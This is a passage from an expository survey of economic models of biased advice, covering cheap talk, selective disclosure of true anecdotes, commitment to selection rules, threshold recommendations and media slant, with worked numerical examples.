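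These losses are small, but they can be larger when the receiver has to choose between just two options. In Ishida and Shimizu's (2009) *Cheap Talk with an Informed Receiver*, the source and the receiver each get a yes-or-no signal about which option is right. Each gains 1 if the choice is right and a small bonus if it is the option they favour. With a bonus of 0.1 and a source whose signal is right 80 per cent of the time, a receiver with no signal of her own gets an honest recommendation and chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time. If she has a signal that is right 78 per cent of the time, the source can no longer convey anything, and she chooses correctly only 78 per cent of the time.

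To see why, suppose his signal points against the option he favours and he recommends it anyway. If her signal also points against it, she overrules him and his lie has no effect. The lie changes her choice only when her signal supports the option and so conflicts with his. If the two signals are about equally reliable, either option is about equally likely to be right, so he risks almost nothing by lying and has a chance of the bonus. As her accuracy approaches his, even the smallest bonus is enough to make him lie. This extreme result depends on there being only two options. Ishida and Shimizu report that if the receiver can choose any point on a scale and the source has a limited number of possible signals, he remains honest as long as the gap is small enough.

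The investor can't easily solve the problem by promising not to look at more evidence, because the salesperson knows that once he has spoken, looking can only help her. Charging her for the evidence doesn't necessarily help either. Moreno de Barreda considers a receiver who finds a signal worth paying for only after the vaguer, more favourable report. For gaps between 1/12 and 1/4, this makes the source even less informative than if the signal were free, because he can get her to check by sending the favourable report.

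One exception, described earlier, is a receiver whose signal is either exact or pure noise. Another is Moreno de Barreda's example of an expert who is much more averse to large misses. In that example, private evidence allows some communication at a gap of 0.25, which would otherwise allow none.

The receiver can also benefit if the source sees what she has found before he speaks. Whitmeyer (2020), in *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?*, studies public evidence that arrives before a fully informed sender gives advice. If the two sides always settle on the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, such evidence never hurts her in a cheap-talk game with only two possible states or only two actions. It can hurt her when there are at least three of each, because the evidence may leave the two sides with beliefs at which even the best equilibrium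 conveys little. She can then lose more from the poorer advice than she gained from the evidence.

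## Experts who choose which true fact to report

Suppose now that the investor can look up anything the salesperson tells her, so he can't invent or change a figure. But he has read hundreds of published figures about the economy and she has time for only one, so he chooses which one she hears. Haghtalab and colleagues call such a fact an *anecdote*, a true, checkable observation that a source can share or withhold but not alter. In one version of their model, an expert with a million anecdotes is less useful to her than a friend with two.

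### Where the slanting stops

The state x can now be any number, such as next year's growth rate, and the investor starts with no idea what it is. A source has n anecdotes, each equal to x plus a random error. Small errors are more common than large ones, and errors in either direction are equally likely. The source passes on exactly one anecdote. The investor and the source both know n and the source's preference gap b.

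The source may also know things he can't show her. In what Haghtalab and colleagues call the *foresight* case, he knows x exactly, perhaps from his own research, but can show her only one of the n anecdotes. Without foresight, he has to estimate x from the anecdotes. Haghtalab and colleagues start with the foresight case because the calculations are simpler.

If his choices lean upwards by δ on average, the investor does best to subtract δ from whatever she hears. He wants her to end up at x + b after the subtraction, so he looks for the anecdote nearest to x + b + δ. Call r = b + δ his target. The two strategies form an equilibrium when the slant that his targeting produces is the slant she subtracts, which means

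**r − δ = b**

The expert's target r minus his average slant must equal the preference gap b. With unverifiable figures, he can always hit his target, so his slant would equal r and this condition could never hold. With anecdotes, he needs a real fact to report. Facts are rarer further from the truth, so the one nearest his target tends to lie on the side closer to the truth, and his average slant is less than r. The shortfall grows as he aims further out, and he stops aiming further once it equals b.

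Suppose anecdotes follow a Laplace distribution around x, so that the chance of one missing x by more than d is e^(−d), with distances measured in units of the distribution's scale. The salesperson has 1,000 anecdotes and a gap of 0.5. If the investor made no correction, the salesperson would aim 0.5 above the truth and find an anecdote almost exactly there. Once she subtracts 0.5, he aims 1.0 above, where he still has plenty to choose from, and each larger correction leads him to aim higher. In equilibrium he aims about 6.8 above the truth, and the anecdote he reports is 6.3 above it on average, roughly where his most favourable anecdote lies. Even a gap of 0.1 leads to an average slant of about 5.5.

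She subtracts the 6.3, so her decision is right on average, but she can't correct for the random variation in his most favourable anecdote. Near the truth, anecdotes are so dense that there is almost always one very close to any given point. Far from it, they are sparse, and the one he sends could easily have been half a unit higher or lower. Her loss is the variance of the anecdote he chose, which is 0.51 in this example. If he had sent the anecdote closest to the truth, her loss would have been 0.000002.

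### Two anecdotes against a million

Haghtalab and colleagues (Proposition 3) compare an expert whose preferences differ from the receiver's with a like-minded source who has fewer anecdotes. Which one the receiver should choose depends on how the noise is distributed. If it is normal, then for any like-minded source there is some number of anecdotes above which the expert is the better choice, however much his preferences differ from the receiver's. If it is Laplace, a like-minded source with at least two anecdotes is better than an expert with any larger number, as long as the expert's preferences differ enough from the receiver's.

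The two distributions differ mainly in their tails. An error of more than four standard deviations occurs about once in 16,000 draws from a normal distribution, but about once in 290 from a Laplace distribution.

A like-minded source with foresight sends the anecdote closest to x. With Laplace noise, the chance that all n anecdotes miss x by more than d is e^(−nd). The closest anecdote's average squared distance from x is 2/n², which is 2 with one anecdote, 0.5 with two and 0.22 with three.

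An expert with a very large gap always sends his highest anecdote. In the upper tail of a large Laplace sample, the highest anecdote leads the second by a random amount with variance 1, the second leads the third by an amount with variance 1/4, the third leads the fourth by one with variance 1/9, and so on. These leads are independent, so the variance of the highest anecdote is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = **π²/6 ≈ 1.64**

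More anecdotes add only tiny terms to the end of this sum. The large terms at the start come from the few most extreme facts and remain no matter how much he has read.

With normal noise, the closest of n anecdotes leaves a loss of about π/n². The top of a large normal sample is distributed roughly like the top of a Laplace sample divided by √(2 ln n), so the variance of the highest anecdote is π²/6 divided by 2 ln n, or π²/(12 ln n). (The 2022 manuscript gives a variance that grows with ln n, but this contradicts its own scaling constant and its conclusion that the variance tends to zero.) The loss from the highest anecdote tends to zero so slowly that the expert must square the number of anecdotes he holds to halve it.

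The table gives the receiver's loss when the source has foresight. The noise variance is 2 in the Laplace columns and 1 in the normal columns, so each column is comparable only with its neighbour.

| Anecdotes held | Laplace: like-minded source | Laplace: extreme expert | Normal: like-minded source | Normal: extreme expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.44 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
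| 3 | 0.22 | 1.41 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 1.55 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 1.63 | 0.0003 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0 | 1.64 | almost 0 | 0.06 |

The extreme Laplace expert is at his best with three anecdotes and gets slightly worse as he learns more. He never comes close to a friend with two. The normal expert always improves, so the theorem favours him, but he needs roughly a hundred anecdotes to overtake a friend with three. The two formulas suggest that a million anecdotes make him as good as a friend with about seven, but they are accurate only for large samples, and an exact calculation gives six.

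### How large the gap has to be

The proof of Proposition 3 uses an expert whose gap is so large that he always sends his most extreme fact. In the Laplace case, much smaller gaps are enough. For a given gap, the expert slants his reports only up to the point where anecdotes are so sparse that he falls short by b. If he has twice as many anecdotes, that point moves outwards by 0.69, and the anecdotes around it are spread exactly as before. His target and the receiver's correction both rise by 0.69, so her loss stays the same. Once he has about a hundred anecdotes, her loss therefore depends only on the gap.

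| Gap (b), in units of the noise scale | Investor's loss with an expert who has very many anecdotes | Anecdotes a like-minded source needs to do better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 2 |
| Very large | 1.64 | 2 |

For gaps up to about 0.5, her loss is close to the gap itself. A friend with two anecdotes becomes more useful to her than the expert once the gap reaches just under 0.5. That isn't an extreme disagreement, since it is about a third of the standard deviation of a single anecdote.

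The published version of the paper, a two-page abstract in the proceedings of a 2024 computer science conference, calls this the "curse of informedness". An expert with a lot of evidence has a lot of slanted evidence to pick from, and the receiver knows it. The authors call the resulting preference *informational homophily*. People usually explain homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, by comfort or shared identity. Here the receiver has no such feelings and picks a similar source because it transmits more precise information.

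### Why the tail matters so much

Noise spread evenly between fixed limits has thinner tails than normal or Laplace noise. The highest of n anecdotes then lies close to the upper limit, and the investor can work back from there. Her loss is about twice what it would be with the closest anecdote, so an extreme expert with a million anecdotes is as good as a like-minded source with about 700,000.

If errors have fatter tails than a Laplace distribution, the expert becomes steadily worse as he learns more. For example, if the chance of an error larger than d is proportional to 1/d³, having eight times as many anecdotes makes the highest one typically twice as extreme and its variance four times as large. With enough anecdotes, the expert is worse than a friend who has only one. In the Laplace case, a friend needs more than one anecdote to do better than the expert, because a single anecdote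 leaves a loss of 2.

These cases differ in how much a very extreme fact reveals. Suppose the investor wants to know whether x is 0 or 1, and she sees one anecdote picked at random. If the noise is Laplace, an anecdote of 5 is 2.7 times as likely when x is 1 as when x is 0, and so is an anecdote of 50. If the noise is normal, an anecdote of 5 is 90 times as likely when x is 1, and one of 10 is more than 13,000 times as likely. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2026) proves that, as the number of observations grows, the highest one reveals the state in the limit only if this likelihood ratio can become arbitrarily large. Observations from the middle of the ranking reveal the state in the limit as long as different states produce different distributions, even if the ratio is bounded.

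Di Tillio and colleagues also show that when the highest observation doesn't reveal everything, less extreme ranks are more informative in Blackwell's sense. An investor who could get the second most favourable fact from an extreme Laplace expert would cut her loss from 1.64 to 0.64, because the first and largest term in the sum would drop out.

So whether the friend or the expert is the better source depends on how often outliers occur, which the investor may barely know. If she wrongly assumes that the noise is normally distributed, she will overrate the expert and subtract too little from what he tells her.

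### How little the friend can know

With foresight, the friend in Proposition 3 knows x exactly and lacks only facts that he can show. The comparison is therefore between two people who both know the truth, one with two facts to show and the other with a million. This friend is quite different from one who has read a couple of newspaper articles.

Without foresight, the result for two anecdotes mostly disappears. The friend's best estimate of x is the midpoint between his two anecdotes, so both are equally close to it and he has no reason to prefer either. If he picks one at random, the investor's loss is 2, the same as if he had only one anecdote. Every extreme expert with more than one anecdote then serves her better.

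The pair can do better with a convention in which the friend always sends the higher of his two anecdotes and the receiver subtracts 0.75 from it. This is also an equilibrium, because her subtraction makes him want to send the higher one. Her loss is then 23/16, or 1.44, the same as with an extreme expert who has two anecdotes. The friend is now worse for her than an extreme expert with three anecdotes and only slightly better than one with four or more. That advantage seems too small to support a theory of homophily.

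With three anecdotes, the friend sends the middle one, and the receiver's loss is 23/36, or about 0.64, less than half her loss with the best extreme expert. So for Laplace noise and large gaps, the conclusion still holds without foresight, but the friend needs three anecdotes instead of two.

Foresight matters more in the normal case. Without it, the friend's estimate of x has an error with variance 1/n, and sending the anecdote nearest to that estimate adds a little more error. He then needs nearly twenty anecdotes to match an extreme expert who has a million, compared with six when he knows x. The expert loses nothing without foresight, because he can pick out his highest anecdote without knowing x.

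The restriction to anecdotes also handicaps the friend in a way it doesn't handicap the expert, because the receiver could believe the friend's own estimate without checking it. If a source with no preference gap may state his estimate while experts must still bring evidence, her loss with foresight is zero. Without foresight, two Laplace anecdotes give the friend an estimate with a variance of 1, which is enough to beat every extreme expert in the table.

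### Longer messages

The model allows one anecdote per message, and its results depend heavily on this limit. If the source could show everything, and the receiver knew how much there was, she could read it all. A limit is often realistic, since newspapers have limited space and readers have limited patience, but it needn't be exactly one anecdote.

Suppose the extreme Laplace expert sends his two highest anecdotes. The higher one is useless because the gap between them has the same distribution whatever x is. The investor infers x from the lower one, and her loss is 0.64, which is still higher than with a friend with foresight who has two anecdotes and sends one. If the expert sends three, her loss falls to 0.39, which is lower than with that friend. If he sends ten, it is 0.11. A friend who has three anecdotes and sends only the best one still leaves her with a smaller loss than an expert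 who sends four. Her loss therefore falls a good deal as the expert sends more anecdotes, but the million he leaves out don't reduce it.

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in theory and in the laboratory in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. Their sender holds N signals, can disclose up to K of them and wants the receiver's guess to be as high as possible whatever the state. In one equilibrium, he discloses the K highest. Communication improves as K rises with N fixed. If N grows instead, communication may improve at first, but it always ends up conveying nothing, because each signal takes one of a few fixed values and a sender with enough signals can nearly always show K copies of the best one. In the Laplace case, by contrast, the loss levels off.

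In the experiment, K was 1 or 3 and N was equal to K, 10 or 50. As N rose, senders showed more favourable signals and receivers became more sceptical, as the theory predicts. Behaviour departed from the theory in two ways. A minority of senders refused to show high signals when the state was low, which made messages more informative than predicted, but receivers guessed too high in all six treatments. Their mistakes were similar in size whether the sender had concealed evidence or selected it, but selection did more harm overall because it was far more common.

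Correcting too little for an expert's slant adds more to the investor's loss when the slant is large. An extreme Laplace expert with a million anecdotes reports a fact that lies 13.7 above the truth on average. If the investor subtracts only nine-tenths of that, she adds 1.9 to her loss, more than the 1.64 that the variance adds. If a like-minded source sends her the anecdote nearest the truth, she doesn't need to correct it, so she can't make this error.

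### When she doesn't know how much he has read

Her correction depends on n, which she knows in the model. Haghtalab and colleagues point out that this assumption rules out doubt about how much information the source has, a familiar reason for incomplete communication.

An extreme expert is much less useful when the investor doesn't know how many anecdotes he has. Suppose she thinks 100 and 10,000 are equally likely. With Laplace noise, the right correction is 4.5 in the first case and 9.1 in the second. She can't tell from the anecdote which case she is in, because she started with no idea of x, so she does best to subtract about 6.8. Her loss rises from 1.64 to 6.9, and a friend with a single anecdote would be far more useful. With normal noise, the two corrections are 2.5 and 3.9, and her loss is about 0.6. If she knew this expert had 100 anecdotes, he would be slightly better than a friend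 with three who knows x, but because she doesn't know, he is worse than a friend with two.

In other models of selective reporting, the receiver doesn't know how much evidence the source has. In *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), the source can drop any number of observations and show the rest. The receiver considers both the make-up and the number of those shown, so a source that drops too many arouses suspicion. The number of observations can't reveal such omissions when every message contains exactly one fact. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) models people who pass evidence to successors who are unsure what information their predecessors had. As communication becomes easier, disclosure becomes more selective. In the limit, the equilibria that pass the paper's tests transmit only the best signal or nothing.

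An institution can sometimes correct for selective reporting when the receiver can't. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, consider a receiver who averages whatever two opposed advocates show her. In their example, one study in five gives a value of 9, the rest give 4, and the truth is the average, 5. If each advocate gets half the space and fills it as he likes, one shows only nines and the other only fours, so she concludes 6.5. Suppose instead that a panel assigns every study its own slot in advance, and the slot stays empty if the advocate who owns it withholds the result. The first advocate can then fill only a fifth of his slots with nines, while the second can fill four-fifths of his with fours. In a large sample, the average of what she sees is 5. Because withheld results leave slots empty, the evidence she sees reflects how rare each advocate's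 favourable facts are, which a single chosen anecdote would hide. This requires someone to register the studies before the results are known.

The remaining assumption is that the investor starts with no idea of x. If she has a prior estimate, she will move only part of the way towards what she hears, and this changes how even a like-minded source behaves. Suppose she moves four-fifths of the way, and the friend knows that the truth is 1 above her estimate. An accurate anecdote would raise her estimate by only 0.8, so he would prefer one that lies 1.25 above it, which would bring her to the truth. He would be slanting his choice of facts purely to help her, in a direction that depends on her prior estimate. The theorems don't cover this case, because they rely on the slant being the same in every state. They apply better to a newcomer to a subject than to someone who already has firm views.

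### Sources that can bind themselves

Everything so far assumes that the source chooses an anecdote after seeing them all, and that the investor can only infer how it chooses. Theorem 5 shows that a source that can commit to a selection rule before seeing any anecdotes sends the most informative one it can, however much its preferences differ from the investor's.

The reason is visible in the source's own expected loss, which has two parts (leaving aside any error in his own estimate of x):

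variance of the anecdote + (b − extra slant)²

Here the extra slant is the amount by which his actual slant exceeds the one she subtracts. Without commitment, he is always tempted to slant b more than she expects, because that shrinks the second part, and this temptation drives him out to where facts are sparse. If he commits to a rule that she knows, she subtracts exactly the slant it produces. The extra slant is then zero whichever rule he picks, and the second part stays at b². He can influence only the variance, which is also her loss.

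Both sides gain from the commitment. The extreme Laplace expert's loss falls from 1.64 + b² to little more than b², and the investor's falls from 1.64 to almost nothing. Commitment removes the curse of informedness, so the better-informed source is again the better choice.

The source needs to commit to a fixed slant more than it needs to be unbiased. For a large number of anecdotes n, the loss from a rule with a fixed slant δ is about 1/(2n²f(δ)²), where f(δ) is the density of anecdotes at that distance from the truth. If a source with 1,000 Laplace anecdotes always aimed 1 above the truth, the loss would be 0.000015, which is seven times the loss from an unslanted rule but still negligible. A predictable, moderate slant is nearly harmless if the source has plenty of facts at that distance from the truth, and the damage comes when the source can't promise to stay at that slant.

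In most cases the best rule has no slant. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that if the noise is symmetric and single-peaked with tails no fatter than Laplace, and n is large enough, the source does best to send the anecdote closest to his own estimate of x. In small samples without foresight, a slanted rule can do better. Their example has three anecdotes with noise spread evenly over an interval of length 1, so the source's estimate depends only on the lowest and highest. Sending the middle anecdote leaves a loss of 0.05, always sending the highest leaves 0.0375, and aiming 0.2 above the estimate leaves about 0.036. A source with no bias would therefore choose to report high figures, and a receiver would be wrong to take them as evidence of a preference gap.

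*Persuading with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the paper, treats commitment as a matter of what the receiver can observe. The source picks a selection rule at the start, and commitment depends on whether the receiver sees that rule, not on whether she sees the anecdotes he left out. One example of a visible rule is a newspaper that announces it will report without bias and would lose subscribers if they found out it hadn't. The contrasting example is a politician who claims to be unbiased and then mentions only good news about the economy. The investor's salesperson is closer to the politician, unless he expects to see her again and she can later check how typical his figures were.

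## Yes-or-no recommendations and where the source draws the line

A receiver can correct figures or facts for a known, steady slant, but she can't do the same when a source can only answer "do it" or "don't." The source answers by its own standard, so even an honest answer can leave out what she needs to know.

Suppose the fund now accepts only one fixed stake. The investor gains x − 0.5 if she invests and nothing if she doesn't, so she should invest when x is above 0.5. If she knew x, her expected gain would be 0.125. Without advice it is zero. Her accountant knows x exactly, but he is cautious and recommends the fund only when x is above 0.8. She should follow his advice, since x averages 0.9 when he says "do it" and 0.4 when he says "don't", and her expected gain is then 0.08. She loses the other 0.045 because he also says "don't" when x is between 0.5 and 0.8, and she can't distinguish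 those cases from ones where x is below 0.5.

If a perfectly informed source draws the line at c, the receiver's expected gain is c(1 − c)/2. This is a special case of a formula in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997), which models a policymaker deciding whether to go ahead with a project. A like-minded source draws the line at 0.5, as the receiver does. If he puts x on the correct side with probability q, however far x is from the line, her expected gain is 0.125(2q − 1). She therefore expects to gain more from him than from the accountant if he is right more than 82 per cent of the time.

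| Expert's line | Investor's gain with the expert | How often a like-minded source must be right to do better | Trials a like-minded source needs to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.120 | 98% | 25 |
| 0.7 | 0.105 | 92% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.080 | 82% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 68% | 1 |

The last column uses the same yes-or-no trials as before. A friend who has checked whether a single industry grew puts x on the correct side of 0.5 only 75 per cent of the time, yet the investor gains 0.083 by following him. He needs less than 82 per cent accuracy because most of his mistakes happen when x is close to 0.5, where they reduce her gain only slightly.

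Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014) point out in *Media Bias in the Marketplace* that acting on a yes-or-no report amounts to delegating the decision to the person who makes the report. The accountant therefore already gets the outcome he would choose himself, so he has no reason to lie, and a promise of honesty from him would change nothing.

Blackwell's ranking also doesn't help the receiver choose between two perfectly informed sources that draw the line in different places, because neither source's recommendation is a garbling, or noisier version, of the other's. Gentzkow and colleagues note that, for the same reason, a newspaper isn't necessarily the most useful one just because it endorses both parties equally often.

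### When the receiver already leans one way

So far the investor would be indifferent without advice. Suppose instead that she gains x − 0.3 from investing, so that on her own she would invest and expect to gain 0.2. Advice is now worth something only if it can stop her from investing. When a source with its line at c says "don't", x averages c/2, and she stays out only if c/2 is below 0.3. The accountant's "don't" leaves her with an average of 0.4, so she invests whatever he says, and his advice is worth nothing to her even though he knows x exactly.

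| Source who knows x exactly | Line | What the advice adds to her gain |
|---|---|---|
| Very keen salesperson | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Keen salesperson | 0.2 | 0.040 |
| Like-minded source | 0.3 | 0.045 |
| Neutral expert | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Cautious accountant | 0.8 | 0 |

A salesperson who likes the fund somewhat more than the investor does helps her more than a neutral expert would. He rarely advises against investing, but she follows that advice when he gives it. A friend who has looked at only two industries, and tells her to stay out if neither grew, adds 0.017, which is more than the accountant adds. If the friend has looked at four industries, he adds 0.027, which is also more than the neutral expert adds.

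Gentzkow and colleagues credit this idea to Calvert's 1985 paper *The Value of Biased Information*. A person already inclined towards one option may learn most from an advisor who is inclined the same way, because only that advisor's contrary advice would change the decision. Letterie and Swank turned Calvert's set-up into a cheap-talk game in which all advisors are equally competent and the policymaker knows each one's leaning. She does best with an advisor whose leaning exactly matches her own. In the investor's terms, she ignores any source whose line is more than twice hers, here above 0.6. A source whose line is lower than hers keeps some value however keen he is, as long as he sometimes says "don't".

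The result therefore holds only if she has just two options, knows where the source draws the line, and can't tell from the source's report how far x is from that line. Her own leaning must also be strong enough that some sources' warnings would not change her choice. Without such a leaning, as in the first example, lines of 0.2 and 0.8 are equally useful to her.

### Advice against the source's own interest

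A cautious accountant's recommendation of a fund is better evidence than the same recommendation from an enthusiast, whoever receives the advice. In the example, x averages 0.9 after the accountant's "do it" and only 0.65 after the like-minded source's. But an investor who leans towards the fund would have invested anyway, so she gains nothing from the stronger evidence. A keen salesperson's "don't" also goes against his leaning, and it does change what she does.

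Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies Calvert's argument to foreign policy. An unexpected recommendation from a biased advisor can warn a leader of a proposal's dangers in a way that a neutral advisor's cannot. If a hawk advises against an attack, a leader who was planning one has good reason to stop, while a leader who was never going to attack learns just as much about the proposal but does nothing differently.

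In *Audi Alteram Partem*, Montanari and Nunnari (2024) calculate how much more reliable a contrary source must be to make up for this. Each source reports the truth if informed and its favourite answer if not, so a report against its favourite is conclusive. Suppose the investor has to guess whether a boom or a slump is coming and gives a boom a probability π above one half. An optimist's error rate is the fraction of slumps in which he reports a boom, and a pessimist's is the fraction of booms in which he reports a slump. She should consult the pessimist only if his error rate is less than (1 − π)/π times the optimist's.

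Let the optimist's error rate be 70 per cent and the pessimist's 30 per cent. If she thinks a boom is 60 per cent likely, the pessimist is the better choice: she guesses correctly 82 per cent of the time with him and 72 per cent with the optimist. If she thinks it is 80 per cent likely, the optimist raises her chance of being right from 80 to 86 per cent and the pessimist doesn't raise it at all. When he reports a slump, she still thinks a boom slightly more likely. When he reports a boom, she is certain, but she would have guessed a boom anyway. (People in the paper's experiment mostly chose the more reliable source at either prior.)

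Advice against the source's interest is strong evidence only if the receiver also knows what that interest is. In Chung and Harbaugh's *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, a salesperson recommends one of two products, only one of which is good, and the customer may leave without buying. If the commission on product A is 50 per cent higher and the products are otherwise alike, the salesperson recommends A every time it is the good one and half the time when it isn't. A recommendation of A is then right two-thirds of the time, and a recommendation of B is always right. Customers accept a recommendation of B one and a half times as often, which exactly offsets B's lower commission.

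If customers only suspect that A pays the salesperson more, the inference weakens. A salesperson who earns the same on both then has a reason to recommend B even when A is better. Recommending B seems to go against the salesperson's interest, so it sounds more honest and is more likely to produce a sale.

### Different beliefs lead to different sources

The investor's leaning can come from her beliefs as well as from what she stands to gain. *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* (Suen 2004) starts from the fact that overturning a strong prior takes strong evidence. A recommendation for the alternative isn't strong evidence if the advisor sets a low threshold for making it. *Mutual Admiration Clubs* (Suen 2008) describes the earlier model as one in which experts reduce continuous information to one of two signals, and people prefer experts whose preferences and beliefs resemble their own.

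The framework of Gentzkow and colleagues can be used to build a numerical example. Three newsletters see the same economic index, which averages +1 before a boom and −1 before a slump, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The even-handed newsletter predicts a boom if the index is above 0. The editors of the optimistic newsletter start out 80 per cent sure of a boom, so they need less evidence and predict one if the index is above −0.69. The editors of the pessimistic newsletter start out 80 per cent sure of a slump and predict a boom only if the index is above +0.69. The investor, like the optimistic editors, starts out 80 per cent sure of a boom.

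| Newsletter | How often she expects to guess correctly | How often she would if booms and slumps were equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 89% | 79% |
| Even-handed | 84% | 84% |
| Pessimistic (she ignores it) | 80% | 50% |

By her own standards, she is right to read the optimistic newsletter. The even-handed one would need about one and a half times as much evidence to serve her as well, and the pessimistic one about 2.4 times as much. So a like-minded newsletter can serve her better than a pessimistic one with twice as much evidence, even though neither prints anything false.

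The last column shows why it matters whether people differ in their preferences or in their beliefs. If the investor prefers the optimists because she loses more by missing a boom than by misjudging a slump, they give her what she needs. But if she reads them because she overestimates the chance of a boom, she would be right more often with the even-handed newsletter. Gentzkow and colleagues make the same distinction when they consider competition. More outlets make readers with different preferences better off, but not necessarily readers with different beliefs, at least some of whom are making systematic mistakes.

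Neither kind of reader, if rational, would choose a newsletter that misreports what it has seen over a truthful one, because in the same framework false reports only make a newsletter less informative. The argument therefore explains why readers want a newsletter with standards like their own, but it can't explain a demand for comforting falsehoods.

The investor expects to read "boom" 84 per cent of the time, and when she does, her confidence rises from 80 to 91 per cent. The newsletter that would then suit her best is an even more optimistic one, with a line at −1.15. The first report raised her chance of guessing correctly by 9 percentage points, but a second report, even from the best-suited newsletter, would add only about 2.5. If reading it costs her more than that gain is worth, she stops. If a slump is coming, there was a 38 per cent chance that the optimists would report a boom,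 and she would then stay wrong. Suen finds that the preference for like-minded advisors prolongs learning, and that the bias can become permanent if information is costly. Opinion can polarise as a result.

### A third option

People's preference for like-minded sources can weaken when they have more than two options. In *Demand for Slant*, Oliveros and Vardy show that if voters can abstain, those who lean considerably towards a candidate want news less slanted towards that candidate than more centrist voters do.

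For example, suppose a voter gains x − k from voting for the right-wing candidate, k − x from voting for the left-wing one and 0.1 from staying at home. A lower k means a stronger leaning to the right. A voter with k = 0.25 uses a newspaper's endorsement to choose between the candidates, and wants it to endorse the right whenever x is above 0.25. A voter with k = 0.2 leans further right and does better to use the endorsement to choose between voting right and staying at home. For this voter, voting right is better than staying at home only when x is above 0.3, so the newspaper should endorse the right only then. The more right-wing voter therefore prefers a less right-wing newspaper than the other voter does.

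### Reasons and degrees of confidence

If the accountant told the investor x itself and she could rely on it, she would apply her own line of 0.5, and his caution would no longer affect her decision. She would gain the full 0.125, and no like-minded source could do better. A source that gives its evidence, or an honest probability, lets the receiver choose the standard.

He has little reason to tell her more. By his own standard, x − 0.8, he expects to gain 0.02 when she follows his recommendations. If she knew x and invested whenever it was above 0.5, he would expect to lose 0.025. So letting him say more doesn't help if she can't check it, because when x is 0.7, he will say whatever keeps her from investing. Letterie and Swank likewise argue that allowing only two messages doesn't really restrict communication in their model, because the policymaker has only two options.

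The result is different if the accountant can prove to her what x is, and she knows that he can. He will show her any x above 0.8, since they agree that she should then invest, and any x below 0.5, since they agree that she shouldn't. If he shows her nothing, she can infer that x is in between, and she invests.

In *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (2026), consumers can pay to verify a recommendation of a risky product. The recommender gains more from a false recommendation than from recommending the safe product, as long as enough consumers accept it without checking. In the equilibrium that the paper singles out, the recommender either recommends every risky product or uses a lower quality threshold than the consumers' own, passing off mildly bad products as good but not recommending the worst.

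Degrees of confidence can matter even between friends, if the receiver has evidence of her own. Suppose the investor with a line of 0.5 has looked at two industries, neither of which grew, and her friend has looked at three others. If all three grew, her best estimate of x is 4/7 and she should invest. If only two did, it is 3/7 and she should stay out. On his own evidence the friend would recommend investing in both cases, so she can't tell from a bare "do it" whether all three grew or only two.

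## Sources whose starting beliefs are unknown

The investor may do better with the source that knows less, even when no source wants to sway her. Suppose every source honestly gives her its best estimate of next year's growth rate, but she doesn't know what it believed before it saw any evidence. Sethi and Yildiz modeled this problem in 2016. One of their examples is a committee deciding on a promotion. The committee may learn more from a senior generalist, whose standards it knows from many earlier reviews, than from a young specialist who knows the candidate's field much better but may use a word like "excellent" in a way the committee can't yet interpret.

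### What an honest estimate hides

Let x be the growth rate, which varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A source whose perspective is μ (the growth it expects before seeing any evidence) sees a signal s with precision π and, following Bayes' rule, reports

m = μ/(1 + π) + πs/(1 + π)

A source with π = 1 gives its perspective and its evidence equal weight, and one with π = 4 gives its evidence four-fifths of the weight. The investor knows π, but she hears only m. To get at the evidence, she multiplies the report by (1 + π)/π:

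m(1 + π)/π = s + μ/π

If she knew μ, she could subtract μ/π and recover s exactly. Otherwise she subtracts her best guess, and her uncertainty about μ remains as noise. Let v be the precision of that guess. Since s itself misses x by an error with variance 1/π, the total noise is

**1/π + 1/(π²v)**

The first term comes from the limits of the source's evidence, and the second comes from the receiver's incomplete knowledge of the source. The second term shrinks with the square of π because a source with more evidence relies less on its perspective.

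Suppose an economist has π = 4, but the receiver hardly knows his outlook, so v = 0.1. The noise in his estimate is 0.25 + 0.625 = 0.875. Her friend has much weaker evidence, with π = 1.5, but she knows exactly how he thinks, so the noise in his estimate is only 1/1.5 = 0.667. If her prior and her own evidence each have a precision of 1, her loss after hearing a source is 1/(2 + 1/noise). Her loss is 0.29 with the friend, 0.32 with the economist, and 0.50 if she asks nobody. It would be 0.17 with the economist if she understood him perfectly.

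The economist becomes the better choice once v exceeds 0.15. In general, an expert with precision π is a better choice than a perfectly understood source with a lower precision f when v exceeds f/(π(π − f)). The table shows this threshold for an expert with π = 4.

| Friend's precision | v at which the expert becomes better | Same threshold as a standard deviation of her doubt about his perspective |
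|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 3.5 points |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 2.6 points |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.0 points |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.2 points |
| 3.5 | 1.75 | 0.8 points |

A friend with half the expert's precision is the better source only if the receiver's uncertainty about the expert's outlook has a standard deviation of more than 2 points, twice the yearly variation in growth. So a much less informed friend is unlikely to be the better source unless people's general outlooks differ more than the facts do from one case to the next. That may be true of promotion reviews, where reviewers' standards vary widely.

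This model also has no counterpart to the curse of informedness, because for any given v, more evidence always makes a source more useful. With v still at 0.1, raising the economist's precision from 4 to 4.7 would make him more useful than the friend.

### Being understood and being similar

The distance between the source's outlook and the investor's doesn't matter, because the formula contains the precision of her guess of μ but not the guess itself.

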